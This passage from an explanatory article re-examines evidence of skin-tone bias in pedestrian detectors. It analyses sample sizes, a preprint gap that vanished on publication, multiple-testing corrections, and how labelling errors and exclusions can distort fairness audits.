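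The 11-point gap is well within these margins. Wilson and colleagues calculated that confirming a gap of 5 points would take about 12,000 light-skinned and 4,000 dark-skinned pedestrians. The margins would then be 1.6 and 2.7 points, which add up to less than 5. Wilson and colleagues knew of no academic driving dataset with that many large pedestrians.

This formula is deliberately cautious, because it has to hold whatever the true scores are. It also applies strictly to averages of one result per person, which AP is not. A more usual calculation treats AP75 as the share of people with a well-fitting box and gives the gap a 95% margin of

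$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.671 \times 0.329}{387} + \frac{0.559 \times 0.441}{100}} = 0.108$$

or 10.8 points. The gap of 11.2 points could then be anything from 0.4 to 22. By the same method, about 3,000 light-skinned and 1,000 dark-skinned people would give an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points. That is a quarter of the authors' estimate, but still ten times as many dark-skinned people as they had.

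The real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because people in the same image often share the same light, distance and crowd, so two of them provide less information than two people in different streets. Wilson and colleagues stress that the "±" figures in the paper's tables show only how much the scores varied when the same model was trained again, so they do not include any of this uncertainty.

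For the training images, the usual calculation gives a gap of −0.2 points, with a margin of error of 3.8 points. That result is compatible with a gap of 3 points among similar pedestrians but hard to reconcile with a gap of 11. Among people in plain view, the gap is 3.5 points with a margin of error of 4.4, so it could be zero.

### Eight models and the same 100 people

Wilson and colleagues respond to the worry about sample size by noting that the gap, usually 4 to 10 points, appeared with different models and learning rates and throughout training. They argue that this consistency should give some confidence that the gap is not entirely spurious.

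This repetition rules out a quirk of one design or an unlucky training run as the cause of the gap. But every test on the validation images used the same 100 dark-skinned people. If a dozen of them happened to be pushing prams or standing in front of a confusing background, most of the models would have drawn poor boxes around those same people.

Models tend to fail on the same images. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 programs that classify photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. On average, two programs were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 62%.

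That similarity lets us estimate how much eight models add. The ImageNet programs were right about 76% of the time, so 85% agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 between two models' results. If the pedestrian detectors were equally similar, averaging eight of them would reduce the sampling error by about a fifth, from 10.8 points to 8.7. Even an unlimited number of models would reduce it by less than a quarter, whereas testing one model on eight times as many pedestrians would reduce it by almost two-thirds. The eight detectors may be even more alike than the ImageNet programs, since they share two closely related designs and one training set.

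With a margin of 8.7 points, the validation gap would lie between about 2 and 20 points. On its own, that would be reasonable evidence of some disparity in box fit. But the same eight models showed no AP75 gap on the training images, which contain nearly eight times as many dark-skinned people.

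## The 2023 study: a gap that disappeared before publication

In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight other detectors on people in the BDD100K training images, using the skin-tone labels from 2019. In their August 2023 preprint, they reported that the detectors missed 38.58% of dark-skinned and 31.05% of light-skinned pedestrians, a gap of +7.52 points. In the version published in *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology*, the figures are 29.71% and 30.15%, a gap of −0.44 points. Nearly all of the first gap came from two detectors, whose miss rates for dark-skinned people fell by about 90% between the versions.

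### Eight detectors and one set of skin-tone labels

Four of the eight are general object detectors. Cascade R-CNN adds more rounds of box refinement to Faster R-CNN's two-stage design, while YOLOX and RetinaNet detect objects in one step, which is faster but usually less accurate. The other four (ALFNet, CSP, MGAN and PRNet) detect only pedestrians. MGAN and PRNet have features for detecting partly hidden people.

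Li and colleagues downloaded trained models, ran each experiment ten times and averaged the results. The repetition probably added nothing, because a trained model normally returns the same boxes for the same image. Each detector's published miss rate for dark-skinned people also corresponds to a whole number of people (3.80% is 30 out of 789), as it would if all ten runs were identical.

The study uses 8,311 images from four datasets: CityPersons, BDD100K, and the day and night halves of EuroCity Persons, which Li and colleagues count separately. They compared skin tones only on BDD100K because they found few dark-skinned people in the European images. King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists* mentions tests on over 8,000 images, but only the 2,233 from BDD100K could have contributed to the skin-tone result.

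Two annotators independently labelled people's gender and age, and an arbitrator helped settle disagreements. The annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.80 and 0.93. They labelled only images with pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and had little or no occlusion.

Li and colleagues did not collect their own skin-tone labels. Their abstract lists 3,513 among the annotations they provide, but these are the 2,724 light and 789 dark labels that Wilson and colleagues had collected for the training images. Any errors in those 2019 labels therefore carry over into the study's new test of detectors. Because the totals match exactly, Li and colleagues cannot have removed occluded people, about 30% of the total, from the skin-tone comparison.

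Li and colleagues do not say which confidence threshold they used with their IoU requirement of 0.5.

### The two versions side by side

The table shows the miss rates and gaps in both versions. A positive gap means a higher miss rate for dark-skinned people. Figures marked ≈ are averages for a pair of detectors (YOLOX with RetinaNet, or Faster R-CNN with Cascade R-CNN), calculated from the preprint's overall averages.

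| Detector | Preprint: light | Preprint: dark | Preprint: gap | Published: light | Published: dark | Published: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | ≈9.4% | 38.78% | ≈+29.4 | 5.21% | 3.80% | −1.41 |
| RetinaNet | ≈9.4% | 38.78% | ≈+29.4 | 8.33% | 4.44% | −3.90 |
| Faster R-CNN | ≈6.6% | ≈4.0% | ≈−2.6 | 5.91% | 3.30% | −2.62 |
| Cascade R-CNN | ≈6.6% | ≈4.0% | ≈−2.6 | 5.21% | 3.04% | −2.17 |
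| ALFNet | 42.55% | 43.98% | +1.43 | 42.55% | 43.98% | +1.43 |
| CSP | 61.38% | 64.77% | +3.39 | 61.38% | 64.77% | +3.39 |
| MGAN | 52.94% | 54.88% | +1.94 | 52.94% | 54.88% | +1.94 |
| PRNet | 59.65% | 59.44% | −0.21 | 59.65% | 59.44% | −0.21 |
| Average | 31.05% | 38.58% | +7.52 | 30.15% | 29.71% | −0.44 |

In the preprint, YOLOX and RetinaNet each missed 38.78% of dark-skinned people, which is 306 out of 789. The other six detectors had an average gap of only +0.24 points. Together these give the headline figure:

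$$\frac{2 \times 29.4 + 6 \times 0.24}{8} \approx 7.5$$

YOLOX and RetinaNet account for all but about 0.2 points of the change in the average gap. With their published dark-skin miss rates and everything else unchanged, the preprint's average gap would have been −1.1 points instead of +7.5.

The exact match between the two detectors is suspicious. If each independently missed about 39% of 789 people, they would miss exactly the same number only about one time in 50. Real detectors tend to miss the same people, which makes a match somewhat more likely, but YOLOX and RetinaNet have different designs. In the published version, they missed 30 and 35 dark-skinned people.

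In the published figures, YOLOX and RetinaNet, the two one-stage models among the general detectors, each missed light-skinned people more often than dark-skinned people. The preprint figures could have suggested that one-stage detectors struggle with dark skin, but the published figures rule this out for both models.

### What might have changed

Li and colleagues do not mention the earlier skin-tone result in the published paper, so they give no reason for the change. They had probably made it by 4 April 2024, when they posted a third version of the preprint. By then the title was no longer *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* but *Bias Behind the Wheel*, and the abstract emphasised age. The abstract of *Bias behind the Wheel* for FSE, a software engineering conference held in June 2025, describes gaps by age and, at night, by gender. It mentions skin tone only in the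 number of labels. (The Argument's *No, Waymos aren't racist* later compared the preprint with the published paper.)

Any explanation is therefore an inference from the numbers. The four pedestrian-specific detectors have the same miss rates in both versions, so Li and colleagues probably did not change the skin-tone labels, the images or the overlap rule. The change seems to be confined to the general detectors, which all came from one software toolbox, MMDetection.

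For the published version, Li and colleagues switched three of these detectors, RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, to the same large 101-layer backbone. A better backbone could have helped RetinaNet, but it is unlikely to have reduced its misses among dark-skinned people from 306 to 35. The same kind of change made little difference to Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, whose average miss rate for dark-skinned people fell from about 4.0% to 3.2%. Neither version lists a backbone for YOLOX, so there is no sign that its backbone changed.

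A different confidence threshold is also unlikely to have caused the 29-point gap. Raising the threshold makes a detector miss more people in both groups, but YOLOX and RetinaNet missed few light-skinned people in the preprint. For a threshold to produce the gap, both detectors would have had to give very low scores to hundreds of dark-skinned people and to few light-skinned ones, and the published results for these detectors show nothing like that.

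A simple processing fault would fit the numbers better. YOLOX and RetinaNet could have returned no boxes for images containing 285 of the 789 dark-skinned people, perhaps because a batch of files was missing. If they then missed 4% of the remaining 504, or about 20 people, the total would be 305, one short of the preprint figure. This would also explain why the two detectors had such similar results. But the fault would have had to affect dark-skinned people almost exclusively, which could have happened if Li and colleagues processed the two groups separately. The published paper does not show whether they did.

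Someone might also have copied one detector's figure into the other's row by mistake. That would explain the match but not the size of the figure, because the miss rates of both detectors later fell by more than 34 points.

Whatever the cause, the published figures are more believable. In them, the miss rates for YOLOX and RetinaNet are close to those of the other two general detectors, which missed 3.0% and 3.3% of dark-skinned people. They are also consistent with the 2019 study's AP50 results on the same people, which were slightly better for the dark-skinned group.

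Rerunning YOLOX and RetinaNet on the 3,513 labelled people would check the published rates with little effort. Li and colleagues list datasets, labels, scripts and results in their replication package. Finding the original fault would require the detectors' output files from 2023, if they still exist.

### Detectors that miss 4% and detectors that miss 60%

The published average gap of −0.44 points combines two groups of detectors with opposite patterns:

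| Published miss rates | Light | Dark | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four general detectors | 6.2% | 3.6% | −2.5 |
| Four pedestrian-specific detectors | 54.1% | 55.8% | +1.6 |
| All eight | 30.15% | 29.71% | −0.44 |

The general detectors missed light-skinned people 1.7 times as often as dark-skinned people. The pedestrian-specific detectors missed more than half of the people in each group, and missed dark-skinned people slightly more often. The average miss rate across all eight detectors, 30%, does not describe any of them, so someone choosing a detector would learn more from the results for either type of detector than from the average.

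The pedestrian-specific detectors have surprisingly high miss rates. Everyone with a skin-tone label has a large box and should be easy to find, since Li and colleagues show that missed people tend to have small boxes. The general detectors follow this pattern to some extent. For example, YOLOX missed 12.6% of adults across the four datasets but only about 5% of the people with skin-tone labels. CSP, a pedestrian-specific detector, missed 37.7% of adults but more than 61% of the people with skin-tone labels.

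Part of the reason may be that the skin-tone comparison includes occluded people. The pedestrian-specific models may also be poorly suited to BDD100K's images, or may draw boxes by different rules from its annotators, so that some people count as "missed" because the model's box overlaps the annotated one too little. The confidence threshold, which is not stated, could matter as well, since ALFNet's miss rate depended heavily on the threshold in the European study by Khoshkdahan and colleagues. The gap may therefore be quite different at another threshold.

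High miss rates also make a gap harder to measure. By the usual calculation, the 95% margin of error on one detector's gap is about 1.6 points if the detector misses about 5% of people and 3.9 points if it misses about 55%. The pedestrian-specific detectors' average gap of +1.6 points is well within the larger margin, and averaging four similar detectors would reduce that margin only a little.

The margin of error for the average of all eight detectors is at most about 2.8 points, even if their errors are perfectly correlated. The published result is therefore incompatible with an average gap of +7.5 points among similar people with similar labels, though it could fit a gap of about 2 points in favour of light-skinned people or 3 in favour of dark-skinned people.

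### The three significant results

Li and colleagues used a two-proportion z-test, which compares the difference between two miss rates with the difference that chance would typically produce. For RetinaNet, which missed 262 of the 3,513 people (7.46%), it gives

$$z = \frac{0.0833 - 0.0444}{\sqrt{0.0746 \times 0.9254 \times \left(\frac{1}{2724} + \frac{1}{789}\right)}} = 3.7$$

If the true miss rates were equal, a difference this large in either direction would occur by chance in about 0.02% of tests. The figure is 0.4% for Faster R-CNN and 1.1% for Cascade R-CNN. All three are below the 5% limit that Li and colleagues set, but the figures for YOLOX (11%) and the four pedestrian-specific detectors are above it. CSP has the lowest figure of those four, at 8%, and its gap is in the opposite direction.

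Li and colleagues report these three results as significant skin-tone bias of 2.17 to 3.90 points. They do not say in that passage which group the bias disadvantages, but their table shows that all three detectors missed light-skinned people more often. A reader who knew only the preprint's title could easily assume the opposite.

The 5% limit applies to each test separately, and Li and colleagues mention no correction for running many tests. Their tables contain 64 comparisons of skin-tone groups: eight overall, 16 by time of day, 24 by contrast and 16 by weather. Even if there were no real differences, about three of the 64 would be significant by chance. The simplest correction (Bonferroni's) divides the limit by the number of tests. For the eight overall tests the limit would be 0.6%, which RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN meet. For all 64 it would be 0.08%, which only RetinaNet meets.

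This correction is rather strict here because the tests overlap heavily. The overlap also means three significant results are not independent confirmations, since a few dozen light-skinned people who were hard to see would have affected all the general detectors at once.

The 2019 results suggest that those people may have been partly hidden. When Wilson and colleagues left out occluded people in the training images, the advantage for dark-skinned people in AP50 shrank from 2.5 points to 0.5, so most of the difference seems to come from occluded people. Slightly more of the light-skinned people were occluded, but that difference is too small to explain the result by itself. The occluded light-skinned people may also have been more heavily hidden, which BDD100K's yes-or-no occlusion label would not show. Repeating Li and colleagues' comparison without occluded people would test the role of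 occlusion. Labelling errors could also shift a gap of 2 or 3 points.

The published paper provides much stronger evidence of a gap by age than by skin tone, since all eight detectors missed children more often than adults, by an average of 20.14 percentage points.

### Night, contrast and rain

Li and colleagues also divided the images by time of day, contrast and weather. They do not report how many people with skin-tone labels were in each condition, but the numbers can be worked out from the miss rates. In low contrast, for example, the lowest miss rates for dark-skinned people were 2.17% and 4.35%, which correspond to one and two people out of 46. The table gives these inferred group sizes and the average gap for each kind of detector.

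| Condition | Light-skinned people | Dark-skinned people | Gap, general detectors | Gap, pedestrian-specific detectors | Gap, all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 2,313 | 670 | −2.0 | +2.1 | 0.0 |
| Night | 411 | 119 | −5.4 | −0.9 | −3.2 |
| Low contrast | 119 | 46 | −3.4 | +1.9 | −0.7 |
| Medium contrast | 1,931 | 478 | −3.5 | +1.9 | −0.8 |
| High contrast | 674 | 265 | −0.2 | +1.4 | +0.6 |
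| No rain | 1,983 | 577 | −1.7 | +2.5 | +0.4 |
| Rain | 124 | 37 | −6.1 | +4.6 | −0.7 |

(Li and colleagues print a daytime difference equivalent to −0.15, but the eight miss rates in their table average out to a gap of almost exactly zero.)

The general detectors missed about the same share of dark-skinned people at night (3.8%) as by day (3.6%), but their miss rate for light-skinned people rose from 5.6% by day to 9.2% at night. Li and colleagues correctly write that the skin-tone difference increases at night, but light-skinned people are the ones missed more often. They add that the average difference is not statistically significant.

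The night figures are based on only 119 dark-skinned people, of whom each general detector missed between three and six. The general detectors' gap widened from −2.0 to −5.4 points, but this change is smaller than its margin of error, about 4.7 points for a single detector. The pedestrian-specific detectors add little evidence, because they missed about 85% of both groups at night. CSP missed more than 92% of each, which leaves almost no room for a gap. The sample also excludes people whose skin tone the 2019 annotators could not determine.

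Li and colleagues measured contrast by converting each image to greyscale and calculating how much the brightness of its pixels varied. They then divided the range of values into three equal intervals. Because the calculation covers the whole image, a street with bright lamps and a black sky can score highly even if a pedestrian barely stands out from the wall behind them. The contrast between each pedestrian and the immediate background would be more relevant to skin tone.

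Li and colleagues conclude that detectors are fairest at high contrast and most biased at medium contrast. For skin tone, this conclusion depends on average gaps of +0.58 points at high contrast and −0.80 at medium contrast, which are similar in size. They also note that four detectors had significant gaps at medium contrast and none did at high contrast. But more than two-thirds of the labelled people are in medium-contrast images, so a gap of a given size is most likely to be significant there. By the same test, RetinaNet's gap of −4.4 points at medium contrast is significant, but its larger gap of −7.9 points at low contrast is not.

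The general detectors' gap nearly disappeared at high contrast, where it was −0.2 points. With 265 dark-skinned people, the margin of error for one detector is about 3 points, so this could be chance.

The same problem is worse in the results for rain. Li and colleagues suggest that rain may reduce bias, partly because two detectors had significant skin-tone gaps in dry weather and none did in rain, though they call the improvement marginal. Yet the gaps were larger in rain for both kinds of detector, in opposite directions. RetinaNet's gap grew from −2.7 percentage points to −8.3 and stopped being significant only because so few people were left to compare. The rain sample had 37 dark-skinned people, so each additional miss raises a detector's miss rate for that group by 2.7 points.

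## How labelling choices can create, shrink or reverse a gap

Both pedestrian studies calculated their gaps as if every skin-tone label were correct, and left out everyone without a label. The effect on a gap depends less on how many labels are wrong than on whose labels are wrong. Errors unrelated to detection only make a gap look smaller. Errors that are more common among the people a detector misses can create a gap where there is none, and leaving out people who are hard to label can reverse one. Nobody knows how many of the BDD100K labels are wrong, so calculations with assumed error rates can only show how labelling errors could have affected the results.

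### Random mistakes shrink a gap

Suppose annotators sometimes press the wrong button, and do so equally often for people the detector finds and people it misses. The group labelled dark then contains some light-skinned people, and the group labelled light contains some dark-skinned people. Let *p<sub>D</sub>* be the share of people labelled dark who truly have dark skin, *p<sub>L</sub>* the share of people labelled light who truly have light skin, and *m<sub>D</sub>* and *m<sub>L</sub>* the true miss rates. The miss rate in each labelled group is a mixture of the two:

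$$\text{labelled dark} = p_D\,m_D + (1-p_D)\,m_L$$

$$\text{labelled light} = p_L\,m_L + (1-p_L)\,m_D$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

$$\text{measured gap} = (m_D - m_L) \times (p_L + p_D - 1)$$

The last factor is 1 if all the labels are right and 0 if they are no better than chance, so errors of this kind can shrink a gap but can't create or reverse one. Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019) proved the same relation in *Noise-tolerant fair classification* and used it to train fair models on unreliable group labels.

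For example, suppose 220 of 1,000 pedestrians have dark skin, and annotators correctly label 80% of them and 95% of the 780 with light skin. The group labelled dark then consists of 176 dark-skinned and 39 light-skinned people, so *p<sub>D</sub>* is 176/215, or 0.82. The group labelled light consists of 741 light-skinned and 44 dark-skinned people, so *p<sub>L</sub>* is 741/785, or 0.94. The factor *p<sub>D</sub>* + *p<sub>L</sub>* − 1 is 0.76, so a true gap of 10 points is measured as 7.6 points.

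The same annotators' "dark" labels would be much less reliable in a European city. If only 3% of pedestrians have dark skin, about the share in several datasets that the Joint Research Centre labelled, two-thirds of the people labelled dark are light-skinned. The factor falls to 0.32, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 3.2 points.

An auditor who knew the factor could undo the shrinkage by dividing the measured gap by it. This also widens the margin of error, so with a factor of 0.76 an audit needs about 1.7 times as many people to be equally precise. The published average gap of −0.44 points, with a margin of at most 2.8, would become −0.6 with a margin of at most 3.7. Random mistakes at this rate could not be hiding a gap as large as the 7.5 points in the preprint.

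*Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information* (Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues, 2021) derives an equivalent formula from the annotators' error rates. It also proves that if the two groups are equally large and the total number of errors is fixed, the measured gap is closest to the truth when all the errors fall on one group. With 10% of labels wrong, the factor is 0.80 if the errors are spread evenly between the groups and 0.83 if they are all in one group.

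### Mistakes that follow the light

Labelling errors on street images are unlikely to be purely random. Shade can make light skin look dark and also make a person harder to detect, so labels may be wrong more often for the people a detector misses. This is called differential labelling error, and the formula above does not account for it.

This example uses the same 780 light-skinned and 220 dark-skinned pedestrians, with 30% of each group in shade. Skin tone does not affect detection. The detector misses 5% of people in the sun and 25% of people in shade, so it misses 11% of each group. Annotators mislabel 20% of the shaded light-skinned people (about 47) as dark-skinned and label everyone else correctly.

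| | Labelled light | Labelled dark |
|---|---|---|
| People | 733 | 267 |
| Missed by the detector | 74 | 36 |
| Miss rate | 10.1% | 13.5% |

The audit finds a gap of about 3.4 points where none exists, even though more than 95% of the labels are correct. If the same 47 errors had fallen at random among light-skinned people, both labelled groups would still have a miss rate of 11%. Collecting more images would only make the estimate of the false gap more precise.

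Bright light can add to this error. If annotators also label 20% of the dark-skinned people in the sun as light, the false gap grows to 4.7 points, because the group labelled dark loses people who are easy to detect. Annotators could instead overcorrect for shade. If their only mistake is to label 20% of the shaded dark-skinned people as light, the gap is −1.1 points, so the detector appears to do worse on light-skinned people. The direction of the false gap therefore depends on how people interpret a dark face in a small crop, and the portrait studies don't settle that.

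The same problem arises in lending, where US lenders often may not ask applicants their race, so auditors have to guess it from names and addresses. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains why such guesses tend to exaggerate gaps. In one example, a rich neighbourhood has 70 people from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged one, and a poor neighbourhood has the reverse. A bank approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one. The true difference in approval rates is 40 points (70% against 30%), but an auditor who assigns everyone to the majority group of their neighbourhood finds a difference of 100 points. The neighbourhood affects both the label and the outcome, as shade does in the pedestrian example.

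Something similar seems to have happened in research on skin cancer. Kalb, Kushibar and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Skin Tone Fairness in Dermatological Lesion Classification*, examined a standard collection of 10,015 close-up photographs of skin lesions from Austria and Australia. Several earlier studies had used software to sort these images by ITA and had then compared how well a model diagnosed each skin-tone group. Kalb and colleagues trained one model and scored the same predictions with three versions of that software:

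- With the first, accuracy fell steadily from the lightest group to the fourth.
- With the second, accuracy was lowest for the very lightest and very darkest skin.
- With the third, accuracy was lowest for the lightest skin and generally rose as skin got darker.

The second and third versions differ only in how they compute the angle when a pixel is slightly blue. For a bright patch with L* = 70 and b* = −3, the ordinary arctangent gives an ITA of about −81°, or "dark". An arctangent that accounts for the signs of both inputs gives about 99°, or "very light". This choice moved about 21.6% of the images to a different group.

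Only eight of the 10,015 images counted as dark under both the first and third versions. A dermatologist who looked at them thought they probably showed Fitzpatrick type III or lighter. Kalb and colleagues wrote that "images labelled as dark skin are actually dark images of skin". The collection probably contains no dark-skinned patients, so a difference between its "light" and "dark" groups would mostly reflect lighting, hair and software faults. BDD100K is a less extreme case, because it certainly contains dark-skinned people and humans labelled their skin tone.

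Two defensible measures of skin tone can also produce different gaps, with no obvious fault in either. Cabanas and colleagues scored one emotion-recognition model twice, grouping the test images first by ITA and then by lightness and hue. The gap in true-positive rate was 9.1 points with ITA and 10.6 with lightness and hue, and the gap in F1 score (which combines precision and the true-positive rate) was 5 and 8 points. They consider the larger gaps more trustworthy, but the lightness-and-hue method put only 52 of 2,864 test images in the dark group, spread over eight emotions.

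The labels' overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a measured gap is right. Awasthi and colleagues trained seven programs to guess people's gender from census records, then used the guesses to measure a gender gap in another model's predictions of income. The true gap was 11.5 points. A program that guessed gender correctly 83.8% of the time gave a gap of 20.5 points. The least accurate program, correct 82.7% of the time, gave the closest estimate, 12.0 points.

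### Leaving out the unclear cases

Excluding people whose skin tone is unclear, as Wilson and colleagues did, is a sensible way to avoid many wrong labels, but it changes which people the audit covers.

Suppose a detector misses 11% of light-skinned people. It misses 5% of dark-skinned people in the sun and 40% of those in shade, and 30% of them are in shade. It therefore misses 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 40% = 15.5% of dark-skinned people, a true gap of 4.5 points. Now suppose annotators mark 60% of the shaded dark-skinned people "cannot be determined" and label everyone else correctly. Of every 100 dark-skinned people, 70 in the sun and 12 in shade remain, and the miss rate among them is

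$$\frac{70 \times 0.05 + 12 \times 0.40}{82} = 10.1\%$$

The measured gap is about −0.9 points, in the opposite direction from the true gap, even though every remaining label is correct. The measured gap would be zero if annotators discarded just over half of the shaded dark-skinned people.

The reversal depends on annotators discarding only dark-skinned people, which is unrealistic. If they also discard 60% of the light-skinned people in shade, and the detector misses 25% of those, the measured gap is +2.2 points, half the true gap but in the right direction. In this example the detector performs differently on the two groups only in shade, so discarding shaded people removes most of the evidence of the gap.

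Stricter labelling can also make an estimate worse. Chen and colleagues tested this on about 17 million US mortgage applications that recorded the applicants' race. They ignored that record and labelled an applicant as a member of a group only if the group exceeded a chosen share of the residents in the applicant's census tract. Raising that share from 50% to 90% increased the proportion of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%. It also increased the amount by which the method overstated the gap in acceptance rates between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones. The applicants the method labelled Black all lived in heavily Black areas, where lenders accepted Black applicants less often than elsewhere.

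An auditor can partly check for this problem without knowing anyone's skin tone, by comparing how often the detectors miss people with and without a label. If they missed the unlabelled people no more often, it would be harder for the exclusion of those people to have distorted the gap. Li and colleagues do not report a miss rate for the 1,466 training pedestrians whom the 2019 labels leave out. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) adds that readers need a baseline, since an audit's results also shift for ordinary reasons. An auditor could get one here by discarding random sets of labelled pedestrians and measuring how much the gap changes.

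### How few labels the published gaps depend on

The published results for the general detectors rest on small numbers of missed people, so a few wrong labels could change them. Faster R-CNN missed 161 of the 2,724 people labelled light and 26 of the 789 labelled dark, a gap of −2.6 percentage points (dark minus light). If six of the missed people labelled light actually had dark skin, the difference would no longer be statistically significant at the 5% level. If 17 did, both miss rates would be 5.3% (144 of 2,707 and 43 of 806). If 34 did, the gap would be +2.6 points.

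The other three general detectors are similarly sensitive:

| Detector | Missed, labelled light | Missed, labelled dark | Missed people to move from light to dark to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 227 | 35 | 26 |
| Faster R-CNN | 161 | 26 | 17 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 142 | 24 | 14 |
| YOLOX | 142 | 30 | 9 |

This error is less likely than its share of all labels (17 of 3,513, or 0.5%) suggests. All 17 mistakes would have to be among the 161 missed people labelled light, about one in ten of them, with no mistakes in the other direction to cancel them out. Wrong labels on people the detector found matter far less. About 300 of the found people labelled dark would have to be light-skinned to close the gap.

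If annotators mistook shaded light-skinned people for dark-skinned people, as in the example above, the true gap for Faster R-CNN would favour dark-skinned people even more. Labelling could explain the gap away only if annotators had instead labelled hard-to-see dark-skinned people as light-skinned or discarded them. The number discarded could be similarly small, since adding 22 dark-skinned people whom the detector missed from among the 1,466 without a label would close the gap, if nothing else changed.

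In the 2019 validation images, by contrast, mistaking shade for dark skin could account for the reported gap in AP75. Judging by AP75, about 44 of the 100 people labelled dark had a poorly fitting box, and the gap would disappear if 14 of those 44 were light-skinned. Nothing in the paper indicates that Wilson and colleagues, who labelled these images themselves, made that many such mistakes. But the result does depend on fairly accurate labels for a few dozen people.

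### Voting rules and group boundaries

The rule for combining annotators' answers affects how many labels are wrong and how many people are left out. Wilson and colleagues used a two-of-three rule and asked whether more annotators should label the people on whom the first three disagreed. Requiring all three to agree would produce fewer wrong labels but leave out more people.

To see how much the two rules can differ, suppose each worker must label each person light or dark. Workers are right 95% of the time for people in the sun and 70% of the time for people in shade, and their errors are independent. The 780 light-skinned and 220 dark-skinned people are the same as before. The detector misses 5% of everyone in the sun, 25% of light-skinned people in shade and 40% of dark-skinned people in shade.

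| | People with a label | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| True skin tones | 1,000 | 4.5 points |
| At least two of three workers agree | 1,000 | 5.3 points |
| All three workers agree | 711 | 2.7 points |

The two-of-three rule overstates the gap because it puts about 50 shaded light-skinned people in the dark group. The unanimous rule avoids most of those mistakes, but it keeps only 37% of the people in shade, where the real difference is. Both rows use the same answers, people and detector. Reporting the gap under both rules would give readers some idea of how much the labels matter, although the true gap may not lie between the two results.

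Moving the line between light and dark can have just as large an effect. Suppose a detector misses 5% of people with Monk tones 1 to 7 and 10% of people with tones 8 to 10, and that all ten tones are equally common. If "dark" starts at tone 8, the gap is 5 points. If it starts at tone 6, the dark group includes two tones with the lower miss rate, and the gap is 3 points. If it starts at tone 4, the gap is 2.1 points. The pedestrian studies put Fitzpatrick type IV in the dark group, so they would understate a detection problem limited to the very darkest skin.

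Using more groups avoids some of this averaging, but it causes a different problem. Paxton, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification*. They trained four kinds of neural network to tell benign from malignant lesions on two collections of images, then compared the results for three skin-tone groups and for six. Every gap they measured was larger with six groups. These are the averages over the eight combinations of network and collection:

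| Gap between groups in | Three groups | Six groups |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10.4 points | 16.6 points |
| True-positive rate | 20.9 points | 28.6 points |
| False-positive rate | 13.6 points | 21.8 points |
| F1 score | 7.5 points | 29.1 points |

Paxton and colleagues take the change as a sign that broad groups can hide differences. Their finding that performance did not rise or fall steadily with skin tone supports this. But part of the increase is arithmetic. A broad group's accuracy is an average of its subgroups' accuracies, so splitting the groups can widen the gap between the best and worst accuracy or leave it unchanged, but never shrink it.

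Chance adds to the increase because small groups have erratic scores. In one collection, the F1 gap for one network went from 5.2 points to 47.1, and Paxton and colleagues suggest that a few misclassified images in very small groups may be responsible. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) used simulated models to test six common ways of summarising differences between groups, including the gap between the best and worst group scores. All six overstated the true differences, and the overstatement grew when a fixed number of people were divided into more groups.

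Sorting the same pedestrians into more skin tone groups can make the gap between the best and worst groups much larger by chance alone. If a detector that misses 5% of people whatever their skin tone were tested on two groups of 300, chance would typically put the two miss rates about 1.4 percentage points apart. If the same 600 people were split into six groups of 100, the highest and lowest miss rates would typically be about 5.5 points apart.

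Lum and colleagues propose measuring the variance between groups and subtracting the part that chance would produce:

$$\text{corrected variance} = \text{variance of the group scores} - \text{average sampling variance of a group score}$$

When a version of this method was applied to a model that predicts income, apparent differences in true-positive rate by race and by age were no longer distinguishable from zero. This problem mostly does not affect the two pedestrian studies. They compare two groups and keep the sign of the gap, so chance is as likely to make the gap too low as too high.

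### Relabelling a sample

The most direct remedy is to label some of the people again, more carefully, and use the result to correct the rest. If labelling errors are unrelated to detection, the sample is needed only to estimate the shrinkage factor. Awasthi and colleagues tried this on 2,883 English and German footballers. One model predicted whether a player earned more than the median wage, and another guessed his nationality from his name, with 25% of the guesses wrong. The true gap between nationalities averaged 14 points, and the gap based on guesses was off by 8.3 points on average. Using the true nationality of 100 players to estimate the factor, then dividing the guessed gap by it, reduced the error to 5.4 points. Measuring the gap directly on those 100 players gave an error of 8.4 points.

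A player's name has little to do with his wage once his nationality is known, so the method suited this case. On the census records, where the errors were related to the outcome, the method gave a worse answer than no correction. An auditor who expects shade to affect both labels and detection should not rely on the method.

The solution is to measure labelling errors separately for found and missed people. A simple random sample is inefficient for this, because 300 of the 3,513 labelled pedestrians would include only about 16 people Faster R-CNN missed, and about two of those would have a dark label. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a paper on correcting labels produced by AI, recommends dividing the sample into such categories and relabelling a set number from each. It also recommends not telling relabellers the outcome, because knowing it changes their answers. For pedestrians, that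 means mixing missed and found people and hiding the detector's boxes.

The correction is then straightforward. The table uses the real counts for Faster R-CNN and invented relabelling results.

| Original label and result | People | Truly dark-skinned (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Light, missed | 161 | 24 (15%) |
| Light, found | 2,563 | 128 (5%) |
| Dark, missed | 26 | 23 (90%) |
| Dark, found | 763 | 649 (85%) |

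In total, the detector would have missed 47 of 824 dark-skinned people (5.7%) and 140 of 2,689 light-skinned people (5.2%), a gap of +0.5 points instead of −2.6. This requires no assumption about shade, because the relabelling captures whatever caused the errors. Relabelling all 187 missed people and a few hundred of the others would take a few days.

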